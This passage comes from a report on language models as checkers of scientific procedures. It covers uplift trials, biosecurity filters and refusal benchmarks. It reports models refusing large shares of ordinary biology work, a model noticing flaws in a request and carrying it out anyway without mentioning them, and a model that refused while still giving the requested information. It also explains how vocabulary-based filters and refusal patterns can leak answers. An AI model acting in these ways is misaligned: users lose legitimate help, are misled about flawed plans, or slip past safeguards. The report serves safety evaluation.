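The study found that claims from less-cited papers tended to be easier to suppress in both sets. Restricted expertise that appears in only a few documents might be easier to remove for the same reason, but the study did not test this.

### What a removal claim should report

Feng and colleagues recommend that developers publish a table showing how much of the removed information a model still reveals in each question format. For confirm-or-deny queries, a useful version would ask about the same facts in every format, before and after removal, and include:

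- **Yes/no checks.** Separate scores for true and false candidates would expose a model that has merely switched to saying "false".
- **Choices from a list.** Some lists should leave out the right answer.
- **Written answers without options in view.** Refusals, nonsense and confident mistakes need separate counts, since only some of them suggest that the knowledge has gone.
- **Reworded and repeated questions.** These show whether the model has lost a fact or only stopped responding to one phrasing.
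- **Open-book questions.** A model that fails without a reference may succeed with one.
- **Related harmless subjects.** A sharp fall there would suggest general damage to the model.

These studies tested individual facts and claims, but a user may ask about a whole procedure. A developer could also ask the model to find the wrong step in harmless protocols from the same branch of science, and include correct protocols to measure the false alarm rate. Asking about each protocol with and without a reference text would show how much the model's checking depends on knowledge that filtering or unlearning can remove.

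## Trials of people working with a model's help

Trials give some people a model's help, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. Researchers call the difference uplift. Trials can detect outcomes that tests of the model alone can't. For example, a baker may still produce a flat loaf after hearing that step 3 is wrong, or may find the mistake without being told.

Uplift depends on what the comparison group can use and which outcome the trial measures. Most trials let that group search the internet, so they measure what a model adds to a search engine. A trial might count correct answers, mistakes in a written plan or finished products of a hands-on task, such as loaves of bread, and a model that improves one of these may not improve the others.

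### Novices answering biology questions

The data company Scale AI and SecureBio recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did long coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with models or without.

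The tasks came from eight benchmark suites, with time limits from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest project. Access to several leading models of mid-2025 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, about 3.5, because odds grow faster than percentages.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four test suites that had expert scores. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question on these suites and experts had at most 30, so extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

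Here are the scores on two suites of multiple-response questions. As before, the single-statement figures assume five statements per question and independent mistakes.

| Group | Virology test: whole questions | Virology test: single statements | Human pathogen test: whole questions | Human pathogen test: single statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5.1% | 55% | 10.4% | 64% |
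| Novices with models | 27.7% | 77% | 41.3% | 84% |
| Experts, internet only | 22.2% | 74% | 31.0% | 79% |

On these assumptions, novices without models judged virology statements only slightly better than chance, while novices with models were right about three-quarters of the time.

### How much of the gain was relayed

In at least 168 of the study's 210 tasks, participants had to choose an option or mark statements as true or false. A participant could therefore paste in the question, ask which options were right, and copy the reply. About 80% of participants with model access asked for a direct answer at some point. The fourfold gain therefore partly measures how well the models themselves could verify statements.

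People did not pass on the models' answers perfectly. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Some novices may have used weaker models or overruled correct answers. Models also disagreed. One participant found that Claude accepted a statement that Gemini rejected, and had to do outside research to settle which was right. Even when participants said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

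The models gave no measurable benefit on the longest project, a virology design task. Participants scored 53% with the models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, which may have left less for a model to add. But only about 15 people attempted this project, so the result is weak evidence about how much a model helps someone who already has a good source.

### Biologists writing a protocol

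Writing a protocol is a harder test, because participants have no options to choose from. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

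| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | not applicable | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. The improvement from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is harder to interpret. Biologists using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, so trial conditions may explain differences of about one failure between groups. The model also did about as well by itself as with a biologist.

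Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two of the Mythos Preview group's protocols had at least four. Reducing the number from 6.6 to 4.3 leaves less for someone else to fix, but the protocol still doesn't work, since one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure.

A perfect checker that identified one wrong step at a time could have pointed out the failures in an average protocol in only four or five replies, although the biologist would still have had to correct each one. Participants could ask Mythos Preview to check their drafts, but Anthropic does not report how many did so or how accurate the checks were.

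### Noticing a flaw and mentioning it

A model may also notice mistakes without mentioning them. In a separate trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote plans for hypothetical biological threats. The graders found cases where the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

Later in 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that outside testers had seen the model detect scientific flaws in a request and carry it out anyway. This suggests that asking "which step is wrong?" could lead the model to point out a flaw that it would not otherwise mention. Nobody has tested this by giving people the same flawed plans and varying only whether they ask the model to check them.

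Mythos 5's card also describes a trial in which seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The model gave what Anthropic calls significant uplift, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison. Anthropic did not repeat the virology protocol trial for Mythos 5 or the later Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic ran an exercise with both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 that shows how much a user's expertise matters. PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams led by general biologists outscored all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. Anthropic reports that with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart.

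Every team had a model, so this exercise compares types of user and does not measure uplift. The specialists working with Mythos 5.1 still noticed that the model's answers had missed a trade-off between resistance genes. In wider testing of that model, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Junior scientists at Anthropic found that it helped them sort good options from bad, but they needed their own knowledge to ask useful questions.

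### From text to the bench

Participants in all these trials produced only text. The research organisation Active Site ran the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to test whether a model also helps with physical work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025.

Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used as a laboratory tool, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The assessors did not know which participants had used models.

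Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three middle tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. This difference is far too small to show that models reduced completion, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result if access to a model doubled the odds of completion.

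The models appeared to help more on individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for that.

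The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People using them requested materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups submitted correct requests at similar rates. Both groups could send in DNA samples every day and learn within 24 hours whether the sequence matched the target. This reliably tested the finished product but did not show which part of their work had gone wrong. Even with this test, completion rates were much lower than the researchers had expected.

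### Can a short answer replace hands-on skill?

One reason for the gap between written answers and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. A model might supply some of it, and Anthropic has described advanced models as a possible source of otherwise inaccessible knowledge about putting instructions into practice. If the baker says that her dough tears when she stretches it and asks which step is to blame, she learns from the answer "step 2" to look at the kneading. She could also send a photograph and ask, "Is this dough ready?" A "yes" would give her an experienced baker's judgement of something that recipes don't describe well.

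A beginner has to know which details to report to the model. If someone learning to bake doesn't notice that the dough tears, or photographs it in poor light, the model has little information to use. Beginners may also miss a mistake because they think they followed the step. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group apparently never uploaded an image, although the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude. Neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged with models predicted success in cell culture. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows beginners what to look for before they know how to ask.

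More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor, so these findings don't show that tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a protection. They cite, among other cases, a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His success shows that an amateur can do such work, but not how many others tried and failed, or whether a checker would have helped them.

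### What people asked

None of these trials measured the effect of confirm-or-deny questions separately. Active Site studied transcripts and counted prompts, which averaged 23 per person per day, but did not report results by type of question. Anthropic's cards do not report this either.

Scale AI and SecureBio came closest to measuring how much models help by confirming or denying. They logged the questions people sent to models, but their published categories classify the participants' own notes, and no category isolates requests to check a user's work. "LLM research" covers both asking a model to find a fact and asking it to confirm one. "Direct answer request" covers both asking which listed option is right and asking for a solution from scratch. "Verification of LLM output" refers to participants checking the model's answers.

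The notes show that some people used models as checkers. One participant used them to "verify or dispute my ideas, and check my work". Another, who had no model, missed having an assistant to check the logic of a deduction.

Evidence conflicts on how much such checking helped. Only 12% of participants chose error detection as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explaining concepts and 25% for finding information. Yet the researchers estimated that access to models raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, and they suggest that such corrections may explain more of the gain than explanations do. Their estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. The raw figures show a smaller gap, with 17% of participants with models and 10% without making such a correction at least once, although the researchers did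 not intend those figures for comparing the groups.

### A trial that would isolate checking

A trial could separate the value of a verdict from the value of full assistance by having people bring their own procedures for harmless tasks. It might work like this:

1. Each participant uses the internet to write procedures for three unrelated foods, such as bread, yoghurt and pickles. Experts privately mark the errors in each one.
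2. The experimenters randomly assign one of the participant's procedures to each of three conditions. In the first, the participant reviews it using only the internet. In the second, she can also submit it to a model that names the first wrong step or reports that it found none. In the third, she can ask the model anything.
3. She revises each procedure, with the same time limit in every condition, and then makes the food.
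4. Judges who don't know the conditions score both the revised procedure and the result.

The review in the first condition matters because people may correct mistakes simply by looking again, as Haiku did when it solved many problems by answering its own questions. Comparing the first two conditions would show what the verdicts added, and comparing the last two would show what explanations and corrections added to the verdicts.

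Suppose 20% of the foods turned out well after a review alone, 35% after verdicts and 50% after full answers. Verdicts would then provide half of the model's total benefit. By the usual formula for comparing two independent percentages, the trial would need roughly 135 procedures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a review alone and verdicts. Because each participant contributes one procedure to every condition, the trial would need about 135 people, fewer than Active Site recruited.

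Scoring the recipes and the loaves separately would show whether the model's verdicts improved both. If they improved only the recipes, the participants probably lacked hands-on skill. The experimenters could test this further by letting people try again after a failure. Each participant would describe or photograph what went wrong and ask the model which step was wrong. An expert who had watched the failed attempt would then judge whether the participant had reported the detail needed to identify the mistake.

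The experts' marks would also show what happens after a wrong verdict, such as whether a false alarm leads a beginner to spoil a correct step. Recruiting participants with different amounts of cooking experience would show how the value of a verdict depends on what the asker already knows. For modeling work in which each failed attempt wastes a lot of time, a cheese that takes months to ripen would be a better choice than bread.

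## How deployed systems treat requests to check work

Whether people can use a model to check their work depends on the company that runs it. Companies usually train the model to decline hazardous requests, run separate filters over conversations, and review accounts whose requests form a worrying pattern. Any of these measures could stop a request to check a procedure, even one that asks only for a "yes" or "no".

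### What the filters read

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses two filters in sequence. A fast classifier scans the messages in a conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. If it flags something, a slower reasoning model classifies the generated response using a list of threats and blocks the response if the risk is too high.

OpenAI wants its filters to block help that would make certain dual-use laboratory work easier for the general public, and one of its examples is troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. This clearly covers an answer that explains a fault and how to fix it. It may also cover an answer that only names the faulty step, such as "step 3", depending on how the reasoning model applies the rule. OpenAI has a reason to include such answers, because it thinks someone attempting serious harm "would likely need repeated,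 tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes new topic-based filters in Fable 5, the version for general use. These trigger when they detect biology or chemistry, and they supplement older filters that block harmful uses of either. When a new filter triggers in one of the company's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. A baker whose recipe triggered a new filter could still have it checked, but by the less capable model.

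A filter that reads only the answers can't assess a bare "yes", because the technical content is all in the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that avoids this problem. This exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then evaluates the response, as the model writes it, in the context of the prompt. If the baker asks whether ninety minutes is right for her dough, the classifier can treat a "yes" as if the model had written out that ninety minutes is right. For a wrong-step question, it needs the user's whole procedure to identify what "step 3" refers to. The final system, which combines this classifier with a first screening stage that uses less compute, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

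### Scoring a model that declines

SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests, whose questions are sets of true/false checks, give some idea of how often models refuse to judge statements. In a report on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, had refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and over half of the molecular biology test. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the pathogen test. The GPT-5.5 version refused 0.1% of the pathogen test and none of the molecular biology test, but OpenAI had switched off its external biology filters for the assessment.

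These rates are much higher than the refusal rates of under 2% that Meta found on WMDP. The molecular biology test covers methods that any laboratory in the field needs, so the rates also show how much ordinary work a cautious system can refuse.

Refusals make it hard to tell what a model knows. Suppose a model gets 100 baking questions, declines 40 and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. There are three ways to score it:

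- Counting refusals as wrong gives 36%.
- Leaving them out gives 36 out of 60, or 60%. SecureBio calls this a refusal-corrected score.
- Counting them as right gives 76%. OpenAI calls this a refusal-adjusted score and treats it as an upper limit.

A refusal-corrected score is a fair estimate only if the model would have done as well on the questions it declined as on those it answered. The score also becomes unreliable when the model answers few questions. Opus 4 answered the equivalent of fewer than ten of the 100 pathogen questions, so a single answer could move its score by more than ten points. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign.

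OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much the choice of method can matter. In the table, the share of questions refused and the middle score are inferred from the other two scores, assuming that every refusal originally scored zero.

| Test | What the model had to do | Refusals wrong (%) | Refusals left out (%) | Refusals right (%) | Share refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Mark true statements | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 7 |
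| Tacit knowledge | Choose one of four options | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 27 |
| ProtocolQA | Write a short answer | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Write a short answer | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 15 |

The expert baseline on the tacit knowledge test is 80%. Astra scores well below this if refusals count as wrong, and above it under either of the other scoring methods.

A refusal doesn't always withhold the answer. On some protein design tasks, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 version refused but kept answering, sometimes giving information that would have earned marks. In one case it said it could not recommend a tool for the stated purpose, but then listed several suitable tools and singled one out. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores exclude such responses, so they don't count the information the model gave despite refusing.

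### BioTIER

SecureBio built a separate benchmark to measure refusals. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 experts with PhDs write 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets according to who should get an answer:

- 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for almost everyone.
- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which it should answer only for verified researchers.
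- 144 prompts on harmless biology, which it should always answer. Some of these deliberately come close to a dangerous subject.

The researchers sent each prompt to 52 models ten times. A response counted as a refusal if the company's filter blocked it or a jury of three language models judged that it lacked what the user had asked for.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the first two sets. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more risky prompts than any other model, but also more harmless ones, answering only 76.3% of them. Most of the harmless prompts that it and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were close to the boundary, where topics include biosafety, vaccines and outbreak surveillance.

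These results go out of date quickly. When the researchers re-tested four models in July 2026, within weeks of the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. Companies can change their filters without releasing a new model, so tests of whether a model will check procedures may go out of date just as quickly.

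OpenAI's more recent models show a trade-off between refusing risky prompts and answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of the risky prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% and answered 95.3%. Astra therefore refused about 66 more of the 398 risky prompts than Sol, and about five more of the 144 harmless ones.

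BioTIER records whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct. A one-word verdict on a procedure would therefore presumably count as an answer, even from a model like GPT-5.4 Nano. That model often declined to produce facts but would judge any candidate answer it was given, usually wrongly.

### Alarming words and hidden hazards

BioTIER consists of single questions, whereas *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which can open files and run software over many steps. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look ordinary but conceal a hazard, which an agent can recognise only by analysing the attached material.

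The team tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters reacted to the wording of the requests. The routine tasks contained more words such as "pathogen".

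Many of the routine tasks had possible harmful uses, so a cautious company might refuse some of them on purpose. That would not explain refusing the hazardous tasks less often. Newer systems may do better. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of the benchmark.

These results matter for requests to check work because the user supplies the procedure and the filter has to assess it. A filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary will block a researcher's harmless protocol if it contains alarming words. To judge these requests properly, the filter has to determine what the procedure would do if it worked.

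### Checking compared with writing

None of these benchmarks shows whether models refuse to check a procedure more or less often than they refuse to write one. BioTIER includes troubleshooting requests but doesn't report their results separately. Two of its nine published examples are questions about what went wrong with an experiment. One is in the dual-use set and the other is in the harmless set, so whether a model should answer depends on the topic rather than the form of the request. Wintermute and colleagues labelled each task by type of request but did not report refusal rates by type.

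*RefusalBench* (2026) comes closest to the right method. It uses matched sets of three prompts that share the same task form but differ in biological target and level of risk. To compare checking with writing, researchers would need to keep the subject fixed and vary the form instead. In the baker's case, one prompt would ask for a recipe, a second whether her recipe was right, and a third which step was wrong.

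In OpenAI's four tests, Astra declined about 7% and 27% of the questions on the two tests where it only had to choose or mark statements, and about 4% and 15% on the two where it had to write short answers. The 27% rate was on the tacit knowledge test, whose questions relate directly to biological threats. This suggests that a question's subject affects refusals more than its form does, but the questions differ too much between tests to be sure.

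### What a developer could do

A developer could have a model refuse to check any procedure it would refuse to write. OpenAI's restriction on troubleshooting comes close to this. The rule is hard to apply when a user submits only one step, because that step may not show what the whole procedure is for. A filter that is too cautious interferes with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mostly on everyday health and study questions, such as interpreting laboratory results.

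A stricter policy is to decline every check in a restricted subject, even harmless ones. This resembles the US "no comment" rule, and it removes the need to determine what each procedure is for. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries come disproportionately from people who work on or study pathogens, and the policy would make the model nearly useless for some of them.

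Giving vetted users fuller answers would lessen that drawback. OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology gives eligible organisations some dual-use help that the public can't get, while continuing to monitor them and block the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that only trusted organisations can use. Anthropic offers a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. The first partners were organisations that defend important software.

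Wybitul points out that if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users are no worse off than before. He puts the cost of a basic identity check at under $2 per user. Checking someone's purpose is harder. Marshall and colleagues warn that people could share or fake credentials, and that confirming someone's identity does not establish their intent. Linking names to questions also creates a privacy risk.

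Vetting also leaves out many of the people who would benefit most from a check. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but the program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A student working alone would not qualify, despite being more likely to make a mistake than an established laboratory.

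Finally, a developer could track what a user learns over time. The beginner needed an average of 13 wrong-step replies to complete her bread recipe, and none of them would have looked important by itself. A system that kept a record of them all could detect that she was assembling a whole recipe. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research suggesting that successful misuse would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, which would give a company time to notice and intervene.

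OpenAI already reviews accounts in this way. Depending on what it finds, it may monitor a user more closely, apply stricter filters, suggest applying for trusted access, or suspend the account. It calls this "a coarse tool", since some legitimate work produces the same pattern, such as a scientist asking many similar questions over several weeks while debugging a difficult protocol. Reviewing accounts also requires the company to keep more information about its users, and it can't easily connect questions that one person asks through different accounts or different companies' models. A strict limit on total leakage would also leave honest users with very few answers, as Glukhov and colleagues proved for questions that overlap with restricted ones.

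### The case for answering

A check can prevent an accident. Suppose step 5 of the baker's recipe is to move a glass dish straight from the freezer to a hot oven, where it could shatter. If the model identifies step 5 as wrong, it protects her even without explaining why. Researchers make similar mistakes with equipment and materials that can injure them or the people around them, and they may turn to a model because no experienced colleague is available. The refusal benchmarks record only whether the model answers, so they don't measure the harm that a check prevents.

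Refusing also protects less if the same person can get the answer elsewhere. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if capable open-weight models answer freely. It puts those models only about four months behind the best closed ones. The argument is weaker for requests to check work than for general questions, because closed models' few months' lead in accuracy could matter on difficult procedures.

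### When a refusal gives away the answer

If a model rejected wrong candidates but declined to comment on right ones, its refusals would reveal which candidates were right, just as the spokesperson's "no comment" did for country z. A developer might try this policy to combine safety and usefulness, because honest users would still learn about their mistakes and the model would never explicitly confirm anything restricted.

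A refusal reveals less if the model also refuses to comment on some wrong candidates. Suppose the bread recipe were restricted, and the baker thought there was a 25% chance that ninety minutes was the right rising time. The table shows what she would learn by asking the model whether it was. It assumes that the model always refuses to comment on the right time and correctly says "no" whenever it answers.

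| Share of wrong times the model refuses to discuss | Chance that ninety minutes is right, after a refusal | Average information from her question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.81 bit |
| 10% | 77% | 0.56 bit |
| 50% | 40% | 0.20 bit |
| 100% | 25% | 0 bits |

The model reveals nothing only if it refuses to comment on every rising time, right or wrong. A developer can achieve this by basing the refusal on the question's topic, before the model works out whether the proposed time is correct. Anthropic's switch to a weaker model follows this kind of rule. When the app displays a notice of the switch, the user learns that the question touched on biology or chemistry, but not whether the procedure was right.

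Such a rule would also stop the model from warning the baker about her glass dish. The developer could attach the same kitchen safety advice to every refusal without revealing anything about her recipe. But she would be more likely to ignore general advice than a reply that step 5 was wrong.
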